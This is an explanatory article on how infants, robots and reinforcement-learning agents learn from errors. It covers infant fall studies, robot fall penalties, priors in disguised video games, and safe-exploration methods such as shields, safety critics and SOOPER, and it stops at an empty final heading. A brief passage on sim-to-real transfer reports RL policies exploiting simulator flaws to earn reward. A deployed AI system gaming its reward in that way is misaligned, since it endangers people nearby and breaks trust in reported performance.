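Danyang Han and Karen Adolph (2021) examined videos of 563 falls by 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months in a laboratory playroom. The infants fussed after 4% of the falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8%. Parents of a third of the infants remembered a notable earlier fall, but only 2% of the infants had needed medical attention.

Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Walking and falling*, summarise how infants land. As they lose their balance, they take quick steps to stay upright, grab nearby furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands. They mostly land on their hands, legs or buttocks. The head rarely hits the floor, and when it does, other parts of the body have usually absorbed some of the impact. These reactions may be partly learned, since infants of this age have already toppled over many times while sitting and crawling.

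The infants went back to playing within about two seconds of falling. They moved around as much as before and did not avoid the objects or raised surfaces involved in their falls. This may be sensible, because most falls in the playroom came from weak legs, poor balance or tripping over their own feet, rather than from their surroundings.

### Why small bodies help

The energy that a fall releases is

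E = m × g × h

where m is the body's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is how far the body's centre of mass drops. For a 10 kg infant whose centre of mass drops 40 cm, this is about 39 joules. For a 70 kg adult and a drop of one metre, it is about 690 joules. Ossmy and colleagues similarly put an infant's fall at one eighteenth of the energy it would have if infants were as big and fast as adults.

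This comparison somewhat overstates the infant's advantage, because a small body also has less tissue to absorb the energy. The adult's fall releases only 2.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Low mass also gives the infant little protection in a fall from a height. If the same infant fell ten metres from a window, the energy would be 25 times that of the fall in the playroom.

Bertocci, Smalley and colleagues (2022), in *Head biomechanics of video recorded falls involving children in a childcare setting*, measured head acceleration in 1,021 falls filmed at a childcare centre, using motion sensors in headbands worn by children aged one and two. In 847 of these falls, the head's acceleration stayed below 12 g (12 times the acceleration due to gravity). The highest reading was 50.2 g, when a 17-month-old tripped and hit his head on a wooden bookcase. Only one child was injured, and the injury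 was minor. Among the 174 falls of 12 g or more, which ranged in height from 10 cm to 1.2 m, hitting the head produced greater acceleration, but falling from higher did not.

### The falls that do serious harm

Han and Adolph describe infants' falls as a "pyramid of pain". More than 90% of falls upset nobody, and these form the base. The next levels are falls that parents remember months later, then falls that need a doctor, and fatal falls are at the top. Ossmy and colleagues report that 0.0003% of infants, or three in a million, die from a fall.

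Falls are nevertheless the main reason that very young children reach hospital with injuries. In *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years*, Groß, Schauß and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,574 patients treated at a Vienna trauma department over 30 years. Falls injured 23,018 of them (77.9%), but only 85 of the falls led to surgery. Ruptures of the spleen, liver or aorta occurred only after traffic accidents or falls from a great height, such as an upper floor.

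Hospital figures exaggerate the danger of an average fall, because parents bring in only the children they are worried about. *Injury from falls in infants under one year* (2017) reports that a Sydney trauma centre admitted 106 of the 916 infants it saw after a fall (11.6%), and that one died. By contrast, *Anthropo-Mechanical Cradles* cites a survey in which parents reported 3,357 falls by babies up to six months old, of which 21 (0.6%) caused a concussion or fracture.

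A short fall can still be fatal in unlucky circumstances. Bertocci and colleagues review studies covering 807 reliably documented short falls, two of which caused fatal brain injuries. In one, a child knocked another backwards onto cobblestones. In the other, a child fell head first from the rail of a play structure onto carpet over concrete. These studies don't represent everyday falls, so their death rate can't be used to estimate the usual risk.

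Falls from greater heights are more likely to cause severe injury. *Pediatric falls ages 0–4* (Chaudhary, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,086 children in Georgia whose falls were serious enough to be recorded in a trauma registry. The odds of a severe rather than a mild injury were about 2.5 times as high for falls of one to six metres as for falls of less than a metre, and 13 times as high for falls of more than six metres. The last figure is very uncertain because only ten children fell that far.

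Supervision creates some dangers as well as removing others. Many of the youngest children in the registry could not have prevented their falls, whatever they knew about heights. Of the 156 children who fell from someone's arms, 131 were under one and 28 were being held by another child. Sixteen of the 27 falls from counters happened after someone had put a baby seat or similar product on the counter.

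Chaudhary and colleagues also cite public campaigns against window falls in New York and Boston, which reduced such falls among children under five by up to 96% within ten years. The children presumably had not learned more about windows, so removing the opportunity for a rare and deadly error can work very well without any learning.

### What a harmless fall teaches

A learner may get little useful information from an error that doesn't hurt. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) had children aged 15 to 39 months and adults walk towards a distinctively marked pit of soft foam. The participants fell in on the first trial. Adults typically learned to avoid falling after one fall. Children in all five age groups needed several trials, although more of the older children learned after one.

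The children may have understood the pit despite this slow learning, since falling into foam does no harm and some of them may have enjoyed it. But the experiment suggests a problem with protection. If children always land softly, or an adult always catches them, they have no evidence of how much an unprotected fall would hurt. This may be partly why the babies in Adolph's gap experiment kept trying gaps they had just fallen into, since an experimenter always caught them.

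### A robot with five penalties for falling

Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated robot because researchers can't raise the same baby twice to compare painful falls with painless ones. The robot was 57 cm tall and loosely modelled on a real humanoid called the Nao.

To give the robot realistic practice, researchers filmed 75 infants aged 15 months from above during 20 minutes of play and mapped their steps. They sorted the infants into five groups of 15 by how their walking varied in direction, curvature, length and number of stops. For each group, they joined four minutes of walking from each infant into a one-hour path. The robot had to follow one of these five paths, including the turns and stops.

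The reward had the form

total reward = reward for progress − c × number of falls

The robot received more reward for reaching each destination faster than the infant had, and lost some if it overshot a stop. The researchers set the penalty c to 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500; earlier work had used 5 as the standard value. They then tested the robot for an hour on either its training path or one of the other four. They did 100 runs for each combination of training path, penalty and test path, for a total of 12,500.

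The robot walked farthest after training with no penalty for falling, on both familiar and unfamiliar paths. It did worst after training with a penalty of 500. Training with no penalty also most improved a fitness score that subtracted the standard penalty of 5 for every fall during the test, so the extra distance outweighed any extra falls. The advantage of a lower penalty was significantly greater on unfamiliar paths than on familiar ones in 8 of the 10 pairwise comparisons.

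But the effect was small. The reported statistics imply that the penalty explained only about 1.4% of the variation in distance between runs on familiar paths. Most of the rest was chance variation between runs.

### What the robot result can't show

Even with no penalty for falling, the robot had a reason to stay upright, because each fall lost it time and so reduced its reward for progress. The experiment shows that adding a penalty on top of this lost reward did not help. It does not show that a learner can do without any negative consequences.

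Ossmy and colleagues suggest that infants stay motivated to practise when falls have minor consequences. That may be true, but the simulation did not test it, because the robot trained on an hour-long path however often it fell. A more likely explanation for the robot's results is that high penalties steered it away from useful movements that sometimes led to falls.

The robot also began with a lot of prior knowledge. A ready-made program, called a walk engine, calculated the path of its torso and where to place its feet. Engineers had chosen the initial settings using tests on a real Nao, and the robot could already walk very slowly before training. Training adjusted 24 of the program's more than 40 settings, such as step size and how high to lift a foot. The result therefore applies to improving a basic walk, and a robot that started with random leg movements might need a different penalty.

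The study's main limitation as a model of catastrophic errors is that no fall could end the robot's learning. Every fall also carried the same penalty within a run, whereas infants' falls range from trivial to fatal. Ossmy and colleagues recognise this and suggest varying the penalty in future work. A robot that had learned to treat every fall as a brief delay would be in serious danger at the edge of a roof. Ignoring small errors may well be a good way to learn to walk, but it is safe only if something else prevents the large ones.

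### When to learn and when to build in

Whether a learner should practise at all also depends on its lifetime and on how varied and difficult its tasks are, as in the two-lever problem of Lange and Sprekeler. A simplified calculation can add the cost of errors. Suppose an agent needs n attempts to learn a skill, each costing c, and then gains a benefit g on each of its remaining turns. If it lives for T turns, learning is worthwhile when

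(T − n) × g > n × c

If n is 100 and g is 1, an agent that lives for 1,000 turns should learn as long as c, the harm from each attempt, is less than 9. If it lives for only 150 turns, the limit is 0.5. Soft landings reduce c, and a long life gives a child more time to benefit. A fatal attempt is worse than one with even a very large c, because the agent also loses its remaining turns.

Lange and Sprekeler tested the effect of lifetime length in a 6 × 6 grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11. After finding a reward, the agent returned to the start and could go back for more. Networks trained for short lifetimes went straight to the smallest reward every time. Those trained for longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest searched for the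 largest. The networks did worse when they were tested with much more or less time than they had in training.

Chance can also determine whether an agent becomes a learner. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a version of the two-lever problem where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring. Some networks learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain lever, although they differed only in their random starting values.

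By this reasoning, children should learn to walk through practice, because their bodies change, they meet many kinds of ground, they have years to use the skill, and most falls do little harm. Refusing to walk off a deadly drop is a better candidate for innate behaviour, but the novice walkers whom Karasik and colleagues tested often lacked this caution, so humans seem to leave much of this protection to adults.

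Lange and Sprekeler describe a related dilemma for robots trained in simulation, which should adapt quickly to the real world before they damage themselves. Engineers could encourage this by giving the robots only a short time to adapt during training, but that also favours fixed habits over the exploration they might need to find the best policy.

### Simulators and resets

For RL agents, errors do the least harm in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) explains that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time and without breaking any hardware.

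Simulators also make it easy to reset an agent after a mistake. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical RL tasks reset the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, often after only seconds or minutes. With a real robot, a person may have to put everything back. They suggest it might be reasonable to arrange such help every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

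To model this, they give the agent a probability ε of being reset at each step, so it acts for an average of 1/ε steps between resets. When they made resets rare in a set of simulated tasks, both standard algorithms and algorithms designed for learning without resets struggled. Agents often got stuck in one part of the environment. For example, a robot arm might push an object out of reach. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reports that removing resets had caused RL systems to fail at challenging tasks.

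One solution is for the agent to learn to reset itself. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), the agent learns one policy for the task and another for returning to its starting conditions. Infants do something similar when they get up after a fall. Purdue University quotes a researcher who observed infants learning to walk and found that they usually got straight back up, unhurt. However, neither infants nor robots can learn to recover from irreversible errors.

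### What changes in the real world

Even an agent that has fallen thousands of times in simulation may not know what a real fall is like. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the resulting loss of performance as

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward that policy π can expect in each environment, with later rewards counting for less. The gap has many causes. Simulators usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and wear out. They simplify friction, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than the policy expects. Simulated people also tend to follow simple, predictable patterns, which is a poor preparation for working near real ones.

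RL can make these inaccuracies worse because it reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that succeeds only because of a flaw in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that using a policy that relies on such a flaw could endanger the robot and people nearby.

A common remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. But Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robot Trains Robot* that badly chosen variations can make a policy too cautious or unable to adapt to real conditions.

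Robots can also practise falling. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated humanoid learns to fall in ways that reduce damage, and the researchers then transfer the policy to real robots. Like an infant's outstretched hands, the policy makes later errors less harmful, although it can't make a long drop safe.

### Withdrawing the support

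Hu and colleagues used a robot arm to support a small humanoid robot, much as a parent supports an infant learning to walk. The arm holds the humanoid by four elastic ropes attached to its shoulders and moves with it as it walks on a treadmill. When the arm detects that the humanoid is falling, it lifts it up to start again. The humanoid begins with a policy trained in 1,000 varied simulations and then adjusts it in the real world. Twenty minutes of this practice doubled its walking speed.

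The researchers compared different amounts of support. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the humanoid improved quickly, but its performance collapsed in a test with the arm only 2 cm lower because it had learned to rely on the support. When the arm stayed low from the start, the humanoid fell often and learned more slowly. Lowering the arm gradually worked best. In the test, the vertical force on the arm averaged 0.95 newtons after gradual lowering, compared with 2.4 after constant high support and 3.2 after constant low support. Each result comes from only three training runs.

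People still had to design the schedule for lowering the arm, and they would need a new one for each task. The humanoid was also small and light like an infant, at 56 cm tall and 3.4 kg, and Hu and colleagues chose it partly because it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. For a full-sized humanoid, they suggest using an industrial arm or a bridge crane instead.

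## How many errors prior knowledge saves: experiments with disguised video games

A fatal mistake in a video game only sends the player back to the start, so researchers can let people make many of them and count them. They can also make some of the players' prior knowledge useless by redrawing the game, for example so that a ladder no longer looks like a ladder. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with adults in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), and their experiment provides the clearest count of the errors people make with and without prior knowledge.

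### The game and its disguises

The player moves a small figure around platforms joined by ladders and wins by fetching a key and then reaching a door. The figure dies if it touches a pink enemy, jumps on spikes or falls below the lowest platform, and the game then restarts. The researchers modelled the game on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that had proved very hard for RL agents.

They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The instructions were to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, with no mention of the goal. Players had up to 30 minutes. The versions in this table had the same layout and the same shortest route, and differed only in appearance:

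| Version | What changed on screen | Minutes | Deaths | Deaths per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Meanings masked | Plain coloured blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Meanings reversed | Enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, ladders like fire, key and door like spikes and enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Objects hidden | As in "meanings masked", but with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
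| Affordances masked | Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 2.3 |
| Similarity removed | As in "affordances masked", but every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| All masked | All of this information hidden at once | About 20 | About 40 | 2.0 |

Minutes and deaths are averages per player, and the last column divides one average by the other.

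Players of the original game could guess what to do from the pictures, and nearly all reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. Players visited an average of 3,011 different positions in the original game, 7,205 with meanings masked and 12,232 with objects hidden. With everything masked, they visited about nine times as many as in the original, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

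### Longer searches rather than riskier ones

The number of deaths is the product of two things:

deaths = minutes played × deaths per minute

Deaths rose about twelvefold between the original game and the fully masked one. Playing time rose elevenfold, while the death rate rose by only about 10%. In this game, then, prior knowledge reduced deaths mainly by helping players finish sooner.

Prior knowledge may also have made each minute somewhat safer. The death rate was about 40% higher with meanings masked than in the original game, perhaps because players no longer recognised the spikes and the enemy. Oddly, the rate was lower again with everything masked, perhaps because players in a 20-minute game have time to learn where the dangers are. The average could therefore hide a high death rate in the first few minutes, which matter most to a learner with only one life.

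Even the original game would have been very dangerous for such a learner. If players died at a steady rate and had only one life, their chance of finishing would be about 4% (e^(−3.3)) in the original game and 0.0015% (e^(−11.1)) with meanings masked. People with one life would presumably play more carefully, but recognising every object on the screen evidently did not keep these players alive.

Misleading pictures slowed players more than uninformative ones. Players took 6.1 minutes with meanings reversed and 4.3 with meanings masked, a statistically significant difference. The death rate was slightly lower with meanings reversed, so the false expectations also seem to have harmed players mostly by prolonging the search.

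A short search can also miss rewards. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues drew a robot and a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Lindström and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations of inherited preferences.

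### Which expectations helped most

Dubey and colleagues rank the kinds of prior knowledge by how much worse players did without them. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating mattered most, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike, and then by knowledge of what particular objects mean and what they allow a player to do. They point out that infants seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months.

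The ranking is weaker than it looks because some disguises included others. The version that hid objects also masked their meanings, and the version that removed similarity also masked affordances. Masking meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding objects added a further 3.4. Masking affordances added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added another 2.9. By this measure, each of the four kinds of knowledge saved players about the same amount of time.

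Three other versions kept the normal pictures but changed how the game worked. Players took about 3 minutes when objects fell sideways, and about the same when the arrow keys were reversed. When they had to alternate between left and right to climb a ladder, they took 3.6 minutes and died 6 times. Each of these changes hurt players' performance less than any of the visual disguises did, but this may be because players adapted quickly to a single new rule.

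### What the players brought with them

The players were adults whose knowledge came from many sources. Core knowledge might explain why they noticed objects, but they had to learn that keys open doors. They probably learned some conventions from other games, such as that moving up and to the right usually brings progress. The experiment therefore measures the value of everything an adult knows, and can't show how much of it is innate.

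The players also lost only a little time with each death, and the instruction to hurry gave them a reason to take risks. The figures for the fully masked game may be too low as well. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and those who finished may have been unusually good or persistent.

### RL agents with nothing to lose

The paper's comparison with RL agents is now mainly of historical interest. The main game was too large for the agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. An RL agent that received extra reward for exploring took about 4 million in both cases. Changing the pictures didn't slow the agent because it had no expectations about what they meant.

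Removing similarity was the only disguise that affected the agent, and it nearly doubled the number of steps the agent needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which is built to treat things that look alike in the same way. So even this agent had one useful prior, which its designers had built in.

### Agents with built-in knowledge of objects

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built much more prior knowledge into EMPA, the agent they describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts with general concepts of objects, collisions, goals, winning and losing. As it plays, it works out which specific rules best explain what it has seen, and it plans by simulating the results of its actions under those rules.

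The study compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object was a plain coloured block, as in Dubey's version with meanings masked, and the colours were reassigned for each person. EMPA's learning efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the games. DDQN, a well-known RL algorithm without this built-in knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90.

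The difference in deadly errors was just as large. People and EMPA typically touched game-ending objects only a handful of times, whereas DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times. EMPA has a built-in assumption that objects of the same kind always have the same effect, so once a red block proves deadly, it avoids all red blocks if it can. This prior knowledge prevents repeated errors as well as shortening the search.

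But it does little to prevent the first error. EMPA begins by treating all possible sets of rules as equally likely, so it has no reason to expect an unfamiliar block to be dangerous. It also explores by seeking contact with kinds of object it has not touched before, so it might well touch one that destroys it permanently.

EMPA also describes possible rules in the same language the designers used to write the games, an advantage that a learner in the real world would lack. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) reduces this reliance on the designers' language by having a language model write the rules as ordinary computer code and correct them when a plan fails.

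The agent described in *AXIOM* (2025) shows more directly how curiosity can undo some of the protection. It has built-in assumptions that scenes consist of objects, that objects move in simple ways and that they only occasionally affect one another. It learned ten simple games from raw images in 10,000 steps each. On average, it collected more reward than two data-efficient deep RL agents in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and did worse than both in two.

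AXIOM's six wins all came in games where it earned a positive total. In the other four, all three agents lost points overall, and AXIOM's built-in knowledge gave it no clear advantage. When the researchers removed its drive to seek information, its average improved in all four games and was better than either rival's. They explain that this drive leads the agent into informative situations that bring negative rewards.

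### Agents with pretrained knowledge

Pretrained models can provide similar knowledge without engineers having to specify it. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) tested whether disguising a game would affect a pretrained model as it had affected people. An RL agent learned a game that required finding a key and opening a door. A vision-language model watched clips of the agent's past attempts and picked out the promising ones for the agent to learn from more often.

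The researchers then changed only the pictures shown to the vision-language model. Learning slowed significantly when they swapped the appearance of important objects (making traps look like goals, for example) or replaced objects with random patterns. With random patterns, the agent did no better than one that had no pretrained model and used a standard method to choose which past experiences to learn from. The benefit of the model therefore depended on its ability to recognise things like keys and doors.

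Newer language models can also learn games whose objects have no familiar appearance. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an earlier, failed attempt, in which a language-model agent had persistent trouble inferring the rules, planning several steps ahead and carrying out its plans. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with models that reason in writing before they act. The games came from the same family as EMPA's, and the models received only the colours and positions of objects, the score, what they were carrying and the result of the last attempt.

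On levels that they solved, people typically needed about 73 steps to get their first win, compared with 65 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the best models, and 4,657 for DDQN. The most successful model overall, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels. People solved 75%, although they moved on to the next level after a minute whether or not they had won, while the models had to win twice in a row. When the researchers switched off written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell to 18%, so the model needed to reason about what it had just seen as well as draw on its pretraining.

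The disguise was not quite perfect, because colour names have meanings too. In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 moved onto an object labelled "GOLD" and died. In its written reasoning, it noted that gold might be expected to be treasure, then concluded that the object was probably an enemy. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for what the models had learned in pretraining, and they also gave the models general hints about this kind of game. They measured steps rather than deaths, so the results suggest that prior knowledge shortened the search but don't show how many fatal errors it prevented.

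A pretrained model can also help an agent make its mistakes in simulation. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Montezuma's Revenge itself. A language model used a demonstration of under 1,000 frames to write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity, for example that touching a skull kills the player. Together, the programs formed a world model that the agent used to plan. After at most 3,000 steps of its own, the agent collected the first key, both in the original game and in a rearranged version with more enemies. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, had scored nothing after 20 million steps.

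If a demonstration includes a fatal collision, the agent can learn about that danger without dying itself. However, the method needed a separate program to identify the objects in each image, and the researchers had to adapt it by hand for each game. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses a similar approach on Montezuma's Revenge and three other Atari games, and reports that planning with a model-written program reached more intermediate goals than a systematic search.

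Fast games remain difficult for pretrained models that choose actions directly. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while each model decided what to do. The models received instructions explaining the goal and the controls, and the best of them clearly beat random play. But RL agents trained on the individual games, which were available for 16 of the 20, came first in 14.

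Much of the difficulty was in judging motion. In the game Assault, an enemy shot can hit the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, so knowing that shots are deadly helps only if the player can tell where they are going. When asked about short sequences from ten of the games, the models correctly answered 61% to 100% of questions about what was visible and where, but only 47% to 74% of questions about how things were moving.

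## A cautious policy to fall back on while exploring

EMPA, the game-playing agent with built-in knowledge of objects, avoids a deadly kind of block once it has touched one. An agent with only one life must also avoid the first touch. One way is to give it a cautious policy before it starts learning. The agent can then try new actions as long as the cautious policy could still keep it safe afterwards, and falls back on that policy when an action looks too risky.

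### Reward within a safety budget

Researchers often describe this kind of task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). As in ordinary RL, the agent receives a reward for each action. It also incurs a cost, which is zero when nothing goes wrong and positive when the agent does harm, for example by hitting an obstacle. The aim is to find the policy π with

the highest J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

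where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the safety budget. Both totals usually give less weight to later steps, so a cost of 1 at step t counts as γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

Keeping costs separate stops the agent from trading safety for reward. In cliffworld, a fall loses 100 points, so an agent would accept a fall that led to a 200-point prize. In a CMDP, the limit on costs stays the same however large the prize is.

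Ordinary methods for solving CMDPs may exceed the budget during training and meet it only at the end. Safe exploration is stricter, because the policy πₙ that the agent uses in each episode n has to meet it:

J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every n

Even this doesn't rule out catastrophe, since the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose a fatal accident has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. If we ignore the discount for later steps, a budget of 0.01 allows a 1% risk of death per episode, and that risk accumulates over episodes. For a 90% chance of surviving 200 episodes, the budget d would have to be about 0.0005.

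Someone also has to express the goal and the harms as numbers. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, point out that safe RL methods usually assume a well-defined reward, which may not exist for complex tasks. In their method, a person drives a car inside a learned simulator, where crashes are harmless, then compares pairs of clips and explains their preferences, for example by noting that one car drove onto the grass. The agent learns its rewards from these judgements.

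### Shields, recovery policies and safety critics

An early way to keep a learning agent safe was a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL* that earlier shields required engineers to know roughly how the environment worked, or exactly what to avoid. Such knowledge is hard to write down for a robot that sees through a camera.

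The researchers' own method learns about danger from recorded data, including examples of violations that people can collect under controlled conditions. It uses this data to train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to violate a constraint later. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. By their measure, the method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

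When a recovery policy replaces an agent's dangerous action with a safer one, the agent sees the safer action's result and may not learn to stop proposing the dangerous one. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the result as if the proposed action had caused it.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate danger. Their agent draws up to 100 possible actions until it finds one that the critic rates as safe enough. This reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, but they consider zero failures impossible when an agent starts without data and learns about danger only by failing. Caution can also reduce performance. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a safety critic made learning faster and steadier overall, but on a cube-rotation task it led to fewer failures and worse performance.

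SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), uses a backup policy instead of a learned recovery policy. The backup policy acts whenever the learner proposes an unsafe action.

Newer shields can learn how the environment works as they go. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield allowed about as many violations in most environments as one given an exact model of the environment. However, the shield's assumptions before it has data matter. With optimistic assumptions, it treated almost all actions as safe until its first update, after 1,000 episodes.

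### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

Wendl and colleagues combine a fallback policy with pessimistic assumptions in an algorithm called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The fallback policy comes from recorded data or a simulator. Training penalises the policy for entering situations where the data or simulator may be unreliable, so it tends to be safe but slow or roundabout.

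SOOPER also learns a world model made up of several neural networks that each predict the result of an action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such networks should agree about situations like those in their training data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The spread of their predictions, σ, therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty.

Before the agent takes a new action, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the agent took that action and then followed the fallback policy. To be pessimistic, it adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

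Q = expected sum of γᵏ × (predicted cost + λσ) over future steps k = 0, 1, 2, …

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent may take the action if

cost so far + γᵗQ < d

Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose that the budget is 1.0, the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.4, and all figures include the discount:

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who acts |
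|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a familiar situation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | The learning policy |
| In an unfamiliar situation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | The fallback policy |

The estimated further cost is 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The predicted harm is the same in both, so SOOPER rejects the second action only because its prediction for that action is less certain.

A total of 1.1 is the estimate for the proposed action, which the agent doesn't take, so it doesn't mean that the agent is already in trouble. The agent runs the same test before every action. The previous action passed, so from wherever it led, the fallback policy should on average be able to finish within the budget. In the proof, the fallback policy then stays in control until the episode ends.

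The check has to look ahead because a harmless state can still make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates this with a pole balanced on a moving cart. A backup policy can bring the system under control from some starting states within the permitted range, but from others it can't prevent a violation.

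### Exploring inside the model

The learning policy practises inside the world model, where mistakes are harmless. Whenever an imagined action would trigger the fallback policy, the imagined episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 10 points and a safe new route would earn 15, the agent learns to take the new route. Ending the episode also deals with the problem Thananjeyan and colleagues noticed, because the agent learns which proposals lead to an override.

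SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to these imagined rewards, so the same σ that makes the switching rule more cautious also makes the planner explore more. In AXIOM, seeking information led the agent into situations with negative rewards, whereas SOOPER's switching rule limits how far the agent can explore in the real world.

Curiosity also expands what the agent may do. As the agent collects data near the unfamiliar situation in the table, the penalty there might fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The total would then be 0.9, and the agent could take the action that SOOPER had rejected. Without a curiosity bonus, an agent might never gather the data needed to show that the best route is safe.

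### What the theorem guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. Here δ is a small chance of error that the user chooses. The theorem has five main assumptions:

1. Random disturbances follow a bell curve, although the researchers say that the proof extends to a broader class.
2. Small changes in the state or action cause only limited changes in the outcome, reward and cost, and the limits are known.
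3. The rules of the environment belong to a known class of functions and are not too complicated.
4. The fallback policy meets the budget in every environment that is consistent with what the agent knows at the start.
5. The uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the true result of every action lies within a known multiple of σ from the model's prediction.

The second assumption is less plausible near sharp edges, where moving a box a few millimetres can make it fall off a table. Some of the benchmark tasks violate the assumption, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the border of a hazard zone.

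A second theorem limits how much reward SOOPER loses compared with the best policy that respects the budget. Under the same assumptions, and provided that the environment isn't too complicated to learn, the total loss over N episodes grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods with comparable safety guarantees often explored first and pursued reward later, so they could perform very badly while exploring.

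### Results in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard CMDP methods, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which don't guarantee safety during learning. The five simulated tasks included making a humanoid walk and steering a robot around hazards. All methods started from the same cautious policy, which the researchers had trained in an inaccurate version of each environment, for example one with different motor strengths. Averaged over batches of 128 runs, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, though some individual runs may have exceeded it. SOOPER also earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget.

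The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted against the budget according to the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash used more of it than a gentle bump. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the budget throughout all five repetitions. It also stayed within the budget while improving on a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

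The cautious policy was useful as a starting point for learning as well as for protection. In a further test, a simulated robot had to reach a target half as wide as the one its cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER and a second agent both started from this policy, but the second agent simply braked when it met danger. It stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned the task from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes, even when they had the cautious policy to fall back on.

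Ending the imagined episodes also mattered, because without this feature the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks. SOOPER stayed within the budget when random noise changed each action by up to an eighth of its full range, even though this noise broke the theorem's first assumption.

### When the fallback policy isn't safe

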